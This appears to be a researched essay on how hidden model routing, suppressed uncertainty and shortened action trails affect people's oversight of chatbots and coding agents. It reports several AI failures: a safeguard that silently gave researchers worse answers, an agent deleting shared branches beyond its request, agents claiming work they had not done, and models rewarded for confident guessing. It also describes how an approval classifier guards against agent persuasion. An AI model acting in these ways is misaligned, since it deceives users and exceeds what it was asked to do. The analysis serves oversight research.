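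On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain as it approached Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots used the same knob to set the aircraft's descent as either an angle or a rate. The French inquiry could not establish the cause for certain, but its leading hypothesis was that the crew meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees and instead set a rate of 3,300 feet per minute, because the autopilot was in rate mode. At the aircraft's speed, the angle would have meant a descent of about 800 feet per minute. The display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate, which are easy to confuse.

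Chatbot users face a similar problem, because the same request can produce a different result depending on a state they have misjudged. In the insurance example, a good record made it sensible to skip a check. If the product has since switched to a less accurate model, the check may be worth making again, but the user assumes the old error rate still applies and skips it.

In other ways, changes are harder to detect in a chatbot than in the cockpit. The cockpit display showed the active mode, though not clearly enough, whereas ChatGPT's menu could show a different model from the one that wrote the answer. Pilots also train on a fixed set of documented modes, in which each setting has a predictable effect. A chatbot's answers vary even when the model and instructions stay the same, so one odd reply is weak evidence of a change.

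The consequences also differ. The Strasbourg crew probably gave a command that was wrong for the mode they were in, whereas a chatbot user's request is usually fine and their mistake is to trust the reply too much or too little. If the router has moved them to a more accurate model without their knowledge, at worst they check more than they need to.

### Reasons for not announcing a change

**Security.** Anthropic gave the most detailed defence of a hidden safeguard while abandoning it, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company argued that attackers can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so making one robust takes time. Anthropic believed it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms.

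This is a real trade-off, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms after the change. The visible filters were already imprecise at launch. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but describes the biology and hacking filters as apparently quite sensitive. Still, Anthropic used visible safeguards for biology and hacking, where it feared catastrophic misuse, so it is hard to see why requests about training language models needed more secrecy. The argument supports keeping the exact triggers confidential, but it is a much weaker reason for giving customers a worse answer without telling them.

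Security is also a reason to keep system prompts private, since reading them can help people find ways around the rules. But users have repeatedly extracted unpublished prompts, so secrecy may offer little protection.

OpenAI had a good reason to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that, after work with more than 170 mental health experts, an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI made these measurements itself. Even if they are right, they are a reason to use the updated model and don't bear on whether to label its answers.

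A label might do harm if it made someone in a crisis feel that ChatGPT had handed them over to a stranger, or led them to reword their messages to get the old model back. OpenAI reported no test of this in its announcements. A small label could show the model's name without mentioning distress, and OpenAI was already willing to give the name to anyone who asked.

A router keeps a product simple by choosing a model for users, most of whom do not want to choose one themselves. A pop-up announcing every choice would interrupt them too often, but they could easily ignore a label naming the model. Small adjustments to thinking time are harder to show in a chat, and dated release notes are probably the best place to disclose them.

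Some subscribers suspected that OpenAI was saving money by moving them to inferior models. The safety routing of September 2025 is weak evidence for this, because it could send messages to a reasoning model, which usually costs more to run. OpenAI does limit its costs by switching users to another model when they reach a usage limit, but its help page discloses this.

### What the complaints can show

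Users' complaints are good evidence that people noticed a change and disliked it. One subscriber quoted by TechRadar called the model menu "basically UI theater". The complaint about GPT-4o is mainly about tone. Its writer found GPT-5's replies more filtered and less spontaneous, but did not report that GPT-5 made more mistakes or that its mistakes were harder to catch.

Another forum post, *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, includes better records. The user had selected GPT-5.5 Thinking, but every answer was labelled GPT-5.4 Thinking. The user's downloaded ChatGPT data listed both the selected model and the one that answered. OpenAI had not confirmed the problem, and the user had been waiting four days for a reply from its specialists. If the report is accurate, the user could see and document the switch but could not reverse it and was given no explanation.

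Forum complaints about a model switch come only from users who noticed it, but the users who missed it matter more for oversight. TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* suggests that many users may not realise that different prompts can lead to different models, though it gives no figure.

None of these accounts measured whether an unannounced switch made people check less or miss more errors. Such switches may even have had the opposite effect, since some users began examining labels and downloading their data once they had lost confidence in the menu. These users supervised the product more closely, but that is not evidence that they checked its answers more carefully.

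## Uncertainty left out of answers

A language model may answer two questions in the same confident tone even if it has a 95% chance of being right about the first and a 30% chance of being right about the second. A user who could tell the difference would check the second answer and might not check the first. Some of the information needed to tell them apart exists while the model is writing, but the chat window shows little of it.

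### Calibration in ten answers

Calibration is the match between confidence and the rate of correct answers. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions and gives each answer 80% confidence. It is well calibrated if eight answers are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only five are.

Good calibration does not by itself show a user which answers to check. Suppose two assistants each get six out of ten questions right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 60%, which is perfectly calibrated but does not help the user choose between answers. The second gives 80% to five answers, of which four are right, and 40% to the other five, of which two are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a user with time to check only five answers can pick the five marked 40%, which contain three of the four errors. Checking five of the first assistant's answers at random would find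 two errors on average.

Researchers therefore measure two things. For calibration, they sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |confidence − accuracy|

An assistant that states 80% confidence in each of ten answers and gets five right has a calibration error of 0.30, the difference between 0.80 and 0.50. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

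### Where uncertainty can be read

A model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token and choosing one. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and scale them to add up to 100%. Open questions are harder because a model can express the same fact in many ways, which spreads the probability over all of them. One workaround is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* and noted that users do not usually see these numbers.

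Token probabilities depend on what the model learned from text that may be out of date. If hundreds of old web pages praise a restaurant, the model may give its name a high probability even though the restaurant closed last month.

**Agreement between repeated answers.** In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Disagreement like this is a clear sign of guessing, and any user can check for it by asking the same question in several new chats with memory off.

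Getting the same answer repeatedly is weaker evidence that a model is reliable than getting different answers is that it is unreliable. The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered either 2 or 3, when the correct number is 1. Someone who asked twice and got the same wrong number could easily have taken it for a fact.

Users can ask the model how sure it is, but the model generates that reply as it does any other text. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which confidence obtained this way was less accurate than confidence read from token probabilities.

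None of these measures reliably detects a misunderstood question. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Every sentence in that answer could be true, have a high probability and come out the same each time the question is asked.

### How it gets lost

Models start out fairly well calibrated because in pretraining, the first stage of training, they learn to predict text and score worse when their probabilities are too high or too low. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

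A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least about equal to the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This limit does not apply to a finished product, because later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know".

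Later training can make models overconfident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several causes, including training that rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct.

More uncertainty is lost when the model explains its answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long and detailed ones, which may teach models to write explanations that are too convincing. A model also generates text that fits what it has already written, so once it has given an answer, it may go on to argue for it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concludes that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, which can lead people to rely on wrong answers.

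The last step is a design decision, because the software computes token probabilities anyway and a provider could display them. But users might read too much into them, as they could with TalkTuner's percentages.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, blame much of the problem on how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

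They propose that tests subtract points for errors and tell the model so in the instructions. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the penalty for an error is t / (1 − t). An answer with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 here, which does not fit its formula.) The 60% guess now earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain.

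| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score of a 60% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Ordinary scoring, which counts only correct answers, can rank the less trustworthy of two models higher. For example, two models might each be able to answer 70 out of 100 questions without guessing. If the first abstains on the remaining 30 and the second guesses and gets six of them right, the second wins by 76 to 70, although it gave 24 wrong answers and the first gave none.

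The scoring rule can also reverse a ranking of real models. In the SimpleQA results for GPT-5, the reasoning model gets 55 points per 100 questions under ordinary scoring, while the mini model, which declined to answer about half of them, gets only 22. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, they would get 55 − 3 × 40 = −65 and 22 − 3 × 26 = −56, putting the mini model slightly ahead. This is only an illustration, because the models were not told about such a penalty and might have abstained more often if they had been.

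Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that abstaining might earn less than an answer rated "fair" that contained made-up facts. Giving assistants a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

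The arithmetic is correct, but its importance depends on how much developers train and select models to do well on these tests. They plausibly do, since companies report the scores prominently. Kalai and colleagues did not test this by training the same model under two scoring systems and comparing the results.

The right threshold also depends on the user, since a wrong answer about a dose of medicine could do far more harm than a wrong answer about a restaurant. Kalai and colleagues accept that a test cannot reflect every user's losses, but argue that even an arbitrary threshold makes scoring fair as long as the instructions include it.

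### What users think the model knows

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the people who read its answers. They used models that are now old: GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for difficult multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

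In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had prompted the models to write in nine styles, one for each combination of three confidence levels ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") and three lengths.

The table compares the models' own confidence with users' confidence in them. The last column covers only cases from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model gave a low probability.

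| | Model's own confidence | Users, normal explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

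With normal explanations, users did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they were clearly overconfident in the models. The choice of questions may have added to the overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-4o got 63% of the study's questions right, compared with 85% of a broader sample. People who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident for that reason alone. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why users were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the model's own probabilities separated them much better on the same questions.

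Longer explanations made users more confident but no better at judging whether an answer was correct. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across the three models, users' discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers set the wording and length themselves and balanced the styles across questions, so the results are good evidence that style changed users' confidence.

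The evidence for matching an assistant's wording to its confidence is weaker. The researchers simulated such an assistant after the fact, rather than having people use one. They discarded the ratings in which wording and confidence did not match, and chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results. For GPT-3.5, the average results over all the cut-offs they tried were still better than with normal explanations, with discrimination of 0.65 and calibration error of 0.20. But this comparison is between people in two separate experiments.

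Matched wording also did not improve people's decisions. After judging each multiple-choice answer, participants gave their own, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model in 39%. The wording gave them a better estimate of the chance of an error (p in the insurance example), but they did not know enough to find the correct answer, which a user at home could look up.

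Prompting a model to sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. On a multiple-choice physics question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When researchers prompted it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a muddled reason and ended by stating that a different option was correct. An assistant with a low-confidence style would need to avoid inventing reasons for doubt.

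### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, on whether expressions of doubt change what people do. In September 2023, they gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search assistant, adapted from replies by Microsoft's Copilot, with links to sources. The fourth saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the internet.

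The assistant answered four of the eight questions correctly. In one group, half of its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

| | AI answers, no hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
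|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Reported doing their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the assistant less and answered more accurately than people who saw no hedges. Because the researchers assigned people at random and had registered the comparisons in advance, this result supports the claim that first-person hedges caused both differences in this setting. General hedges produced differences in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance.

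The improvement seems to have come from less overreliance. On the four questions that the assistant got wrong, 33.0% of answers were correct in the group that used the assistant without hedges, compared with 64.7% in the group without AI. Hedges raised accuracy on these questions, but not to the level of the group without AI. The researchers describe this breakdown as exploratory.

People also checked answers more often when they saw a hedge. In the first-person group, they reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. This is some of the most direct evidence so far that changing what an assistant displays can change how people supervise it. However, the researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges did not reveal any hidden uncertainty. They made people more cautious in general, which helped because the assistant was wrong half the time.

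Participants who had no AI did best and spent less time on each question (about 1.6 minutes, against 2.1 for those who saw AI answers without hedges). This shows how strongly a ready answer discouraged people from searching. It does not show that people would be better off without current products, because the assistant in the study was right only half the time.

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, draws on this experiment. It recommends first-person hedges and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, so designers should test them with actual users. One of its suggested phrases is "I am 60% confident that…", a numerical form that Kim and colleagues did not test.

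### Marking the doubtful parts

A hedge at the start of an answer does not show which part is doubtful. More detailed displays are meant to show this, but they may not encourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared displays of uncertainty for individual tokens, for the relations an answer describes, and for the whole answer.

Marking individual tokens as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because highlighting a few doubtful words makes the rest look verified. The researchers conclude that such detailed marking can increase acceptance without helping people detect errors.

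Showing uncertainty for relations had a different drawback. People clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches. They reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information, but they did not agree with the AI more often. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking outside evidence. In Kim's experiment, by contrast, people searched more when they saw a first-person hedge.

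The relation display and the single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers, but token marking did not. Token marking, the most detailed display, could therefore be the worst of the three for a provider that wants users to be more careful.

### A market of good and bad AI systems

Users may not know how good a system is overall, in addition to not knowing how uncertain a single answer is, much as a used-car buyer may not know the quality of a car. Erlei and colleagues tested how people cope with this in a simulated market with 330 participants.

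Each participant made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Each correct decision earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents. After every round, participants learned whether the decision had been right, and new systems replaced the old ones, so people could learn about the market in general but not about a particular system.

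Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the condition, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The researchers did not tell participants how many. They also varied what participants could see:

- With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy in tests. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had high scores too.
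- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good systems with certainty. The researchers used this only in the market with nine bad systems.

These figures determine when delegating makes sense. When there are six bad systems, two of them have high test scores, as do four good systems. Someone who picks a high-scoring system at random therefore has a two-thirds chance of getting a good one. Their chance of a correct decision is 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 15% = 65%. The same calculation gives the other values below.

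| Bad systems out of ten | No disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | Not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. A typical participant should therefore have delegated everything when three systems were bad. When nine were bad, the participant should have delegated nothing unless full disclosure revealed the good one. When six were bad, delegating made sense only if the test scores were visible.

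People did not come close to this. Across the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure conditions, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. This was too little delegation when few systems were bad and too much when many were. People also overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates barely improved over the 30 rounds.

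Test scores made no significant difference to how often people delegated, but they helped people avoid bad systems. With three bad systems, participants who saw the scores earned 36 more coins per ten decisions than those who saw only names, worth just over one extra correct decision. With six, they earned 24 more. With nine, they earned 8 more, a gain that could have been due to chance.

Full disclosure had a much larger effect. In the market with nine bad systems, it added 91 coins per ten decisions, or about three correct decisions. People still delegated only 57.7% of decisions, although they could see which system would be right 90% of the time. Delegating so little cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but did not test them.

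The researchers preregistered the study and describe the assignment of people to conditions as balanced. The groups had similar attitudes to risk and similar knowledge of AI. If the assignment was also random, disclosure caused the differences in earnings. The links between personal traits and delegation are only correlations. For example, people who knew a task better delegated less, but their knowledge may not have been the reason.

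Without disclosure, participants could base their trust only on how the systems performed. They learned little about the market even with immediate, accurate feedback. ChatGPT's users rarely get such feedback, though they can use one product for years and learn how it tends to behave. They are also unlikely to encounter a product as bad as the experiment's worst systems, whose advice was wrong 85% of the time, far worse than a coin toss.

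Prices were fixed and sellers made no decisions, so the experiment could not show whether bad systems drive good ones out of the market. Unlike the wary buyers in Akerlof's model, participants kept delegating about a third of their decisions in a market where doing so usually lost them money.

### Can warnings do more harm than good?

Users in both Steyvers's and Kim's experiments responded to doubts about particular answers, which counts against the objection that people will ignore displayed uncertainty. But the response was often too small. People in Kim's first-person group still gave the same answer as the assistant on 73.4% of the questions where it expressed doubt. People may well ignore the general disclaimers that many chatbots carry, because these look the same under every answer.

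A more serious objection is that warnings lead people to reject correct answers. Kim and colleagues' exploratory figures allow a rough estimate of this harm.

| Participants' accuracy | No hedge on the answer | Hedge on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person group, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| General group, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| General group, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

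In the first-person group, a hedge added 8.4 points when the assistant was wrong and subtracted 3.0 points when it was right. For an assistant that is wrong half the time, the gain outweighs the loss. But if the same figures held for a more accurate assistant, hedges placed at random would do more harm than good once it was right more than about 74% of the time. For general hedges, that threshold would be about 57%. These estimates are imprecise, and people might react differently to an assistant with a better record.

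An accurate assistant therefore needs to hedge the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose it gets 90 out of 100 answers right and hedges 20 of them. If it chooses those 20 at random, it will typically hedge 18 right answers and two wrong ones, and on the first-person figures its users will lose more than they gain. If the 20 include eight of the ten errors, its users will gain more than they lose. This takes good discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as good calibration. If the assistant reported 90% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated but would not help its users find any of the errors.

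A provider may also leave doubts out because expressing them can make people less willing to use its product. In Kim's experiment, first-person hedges made participants more accurate but lowered their average willingness to use the assistant from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. One participant complained that the assistant was "very non-committal". A company that judges its product by how much people want to use it could conclude from these results that it should remove the hedges.

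## How people approve and monitor coding agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files, run commands and install software on a developer's computer, so their mistakes can do harm directly, whereas a wrong answer in a chat does little harm until someone acts on it. Users may miss what the agent did, as well as what went into its decision. To help users supervise, these products usually ask for permission before an action and provide an action trail, the record of the agent's steps that the user can see.

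### From request to result

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in Git, the software most programmers use to track versions of their code. Some branches exist only on the developer's computer, and others on a server that colleagues share. The developer means the local ones, but the agent decides to delete branches on the server. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a similar mistake among incidents inside the company.

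| Stage | What happens | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer asks for a clean-up | Prevent the mistake by writing "local branches only", or by setting limits on commands in advance |
| Proposed action | The agent picks the branches and writes a command to delete them | Notice the misunderstanding, if the product shows a plan or the command |
| Approval prompt | The software pauses and shows the command | Prevent the deletion by refusing |
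| Execution | The command runs | Interrupt it, though a short command may finish first |
| Action trail | The product lists the command and perhaps its output | Notice which branches have gone |
| Final result | The agent reports that it has cleaned up | Undo the deletion, if someone still has a copy |

Some actions don't require approval. By default, Claude Code asked before it ran a command or changed a file, but it could read files without asking. If it opened a file containing passwords, the developer could learn this only from the action trail.

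*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, points out that the effects of an agent's action may never appear in the resulting code. A developer could read every changed line and still not learn that the agent had uploaded a file to an outside service. Restoring an earlier version of the code with Git would not undo the upload.

### What developers say they do

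*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. The interviewees mostly understood agents through the file changes, logs, output and reasoning shown on the screen. They were less sure how an agent chose its next step, when it would ask for permission and where their data went. One reported not really being able to tell what subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts, were doing or what instructions they had.

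In the survey, 73.0% of the 115 respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6% expressed doubt that agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 people must have given both answers. Perhaps they felt they understood the technology in general but could not vouch for a particular session.

The questions about permissions went to 107 people, excluding those who had never noticed an agent asking for permission. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

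| What respondents reported doing | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Reading permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming them | 33.6% |
| Approving them by default | 20.6% |
| Interrupting, redirecting or stopping the agent | 69.2% |
| Checking the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Setting limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Letting the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Reviewing changes step by step | 30.8% |

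Some of the 40.2% still supervise their agents. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least ten of these people also reported interrupting or redirecting agents. One interviewee, for example, was comfortable leaving an agent to write small tests in a single folder, but the same person might watch closely while it changed a customer database.

People decided on permissions mainly by judging how much could go wrong and whether the action fitted the task. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to let an agent read than do other things, and 82.2% were more willing to grant access in an isolated environment. More than half would never give an agent administrator rights, and 61.7% would never give it sensitive data. Preferring read-only access makes sense for preventing file deletion but less sense for preventing leaks, because an agent has to read a secret before it can leak it.

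Time pressure was one reason for checking less. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading nothing, testing whether the program worked and shipping it. Some respondents (31.8%) said they relaxed their oversight because they had seen the agent do well several times. Fatigue and the amount of text also mattered, with 42.1% sometimes cutting short or skipping the agent's displayed reasoning. Several interviewees paid less attention because they ran the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach.

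Some of these reasons for not watching an agent are more worrying than others. A sandbox still limits the agent when nobody is watching, so a developer who relies on one has replaced one kind of control with another. A deadline provides no such control. Relying on an agent's good record is performance-based trust, and so is shipping a program because it passed a test, without looking at how the agent produced it.

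The survey's findings depend on respondents' memory and candour, because Salerno and colleagues did not observe anyone at work. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. The respondents were volunteers recruited through industry contacts and social media, and they may have had stronger views about permissions than most developers. The survey also can't show how many of the people who read requests carefully would have caught a dangerous one.

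### When Claude Code stopped listing file names

Early in 2026, Anthropic shortened Claude Code's action trail, which had named the files the agent read and the text it searched for. From version 2.1.20, the default display collapsed these details into a line such as "Read 3 files". File names still appeared briefly while the agent was reading, but the line that remained afterward omitted them.

A developer who writes as Yoshi protested the change in a blog post titled "Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down". According to Tessl, a company that makes tools for managing agents, the change also prompted a developer to build a free program that restored the details.

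On the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user wrote that he could often tell from the file names when to interrupt the agent and give it more context. Since the agent didn't need approval to read a file, seeing these names was his main chance to notice that it was looking in the wrong place. Another user, who listens to the output instead of reading it, objected that users now had to choose between no information and far too much.

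Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who posts as bcherny, explained that the agent's output had begun to overwhelm the terminal, the text window in which it runs. He wanted defaults that suited most users and settings for everyone else. Anthropic then made the file paths available through "verbose mode", an existing option for more detailed output, and kept the short display as the default. Some users replied that this was not the same as showing the paths in the default display, and that it spoiled verbose mode for people who wanted full detail.

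Cherny's reason has some merit. It is easy to miss the one file that matters in a list of 200, and the developers in Salerno's survey complained of overload themselves. But 26.2% of them watched which files an agent read, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed. Developers can't tell from a count whether the agent read the right files or opened one containing passwords. A display that named unexpected or sensitive files and counted the rest would have been short and still useful for supervision.

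Anthropic also turned off summaries of Claude Code's reasoning by default in interactive sessions, though users can turn them back on in the settings. Cursor, a rival coding tool, collapses some of the agent's code changes in its chat. A user called zanawar complained about this in *Code changes made when building a plan are hidden in chat*, having relied on seeing the changes to notice when the agent talked about a task without doing it. Cursor replied that the design was intentional because agents now work for longer, and that users can expand the entry to see the changes.

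The complaints show that some people used the longer records of what their coding agents did to supervise them, but not how many people did this or whether anyone missed more mistakes after the records were shortened.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that when Claude Code first came out, she read every permission prompt extremely carefully and often refused. Many users no longer seem to be this careful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared usage data from new and experienced Claude Code users.

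New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, as The Decoder reported. By the time people had completed about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Interruptions also became more common, according to Blockchain News, rising from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the work that an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

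As people come to trust the agent, they seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong. The interruptions suggest that they haven't stopped supervising, because a person has to be paying some attention to interrupt at a sensible moment. Interrupting or redirecting the agent was also the most common form of oversight in the survey.

The rise in interruptions may not mean that experienced users monitor the agent more closely. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, whereas someone on automatic approval has to interrupt it, so some of the added interruptions may just replace refusals. Interruptions are also counted per turn, and the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026. If experienced users give the agent longer tasks, each turn contains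 more actions that could go wrong, and interruptions per action may have fallen even as interruptions per turn rose. Nobody knows how closely users were watching during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

The experienced users were also an unusual group. The data on automatic approval, which Anthropic published in February, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who gave up the agent after a bad experience would not be in this group. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the shift may come from people setting up the product the way they had always wanted it.

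Anthropic's August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the earlier engineering post, though the two figures may not be comparable. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether users catch dangerous prompts. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A user who approves 97% refuses 30, which could include all ten of the dangerous ones or none. Plans also give people more to disagree with, such as a method they dislike, so a rejected plan doesn't necessarily mean the user found a risk. Still, the 39% suggests that people do examine an agent's work when asked about something they understand and care about.

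This evidence suggests that many experienced users have moved from checking individual commands to reviewing plans, interrupting the agent and checking results. It is unknown whether this catches as many mistakes. The change also makes the trail of the agent's actions more important, because people who no longer approve each step depend on it to know when to step in. Anthropic shortened that trail at about the time its data showed users making this change.

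### Letting software approve

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to another AI system. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend this default to most Claude apps.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can freely read files and edit those inside the project. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as running commands, before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way or prompts the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

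Anthropic paid for a test comparing the classifier with 1,053 professional testers. Each tester worked on a coding task, and partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

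The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because they were working in a test environment where a mistake would not damage their own code, and they were being paid to get through a task. Low stakes don't easily explain the drop in longer sessions, since the stakes were the same throughout. The drop is consistent with repeated prompts wearing down attention, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the others.

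Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have been more likely to keep approving by hand.

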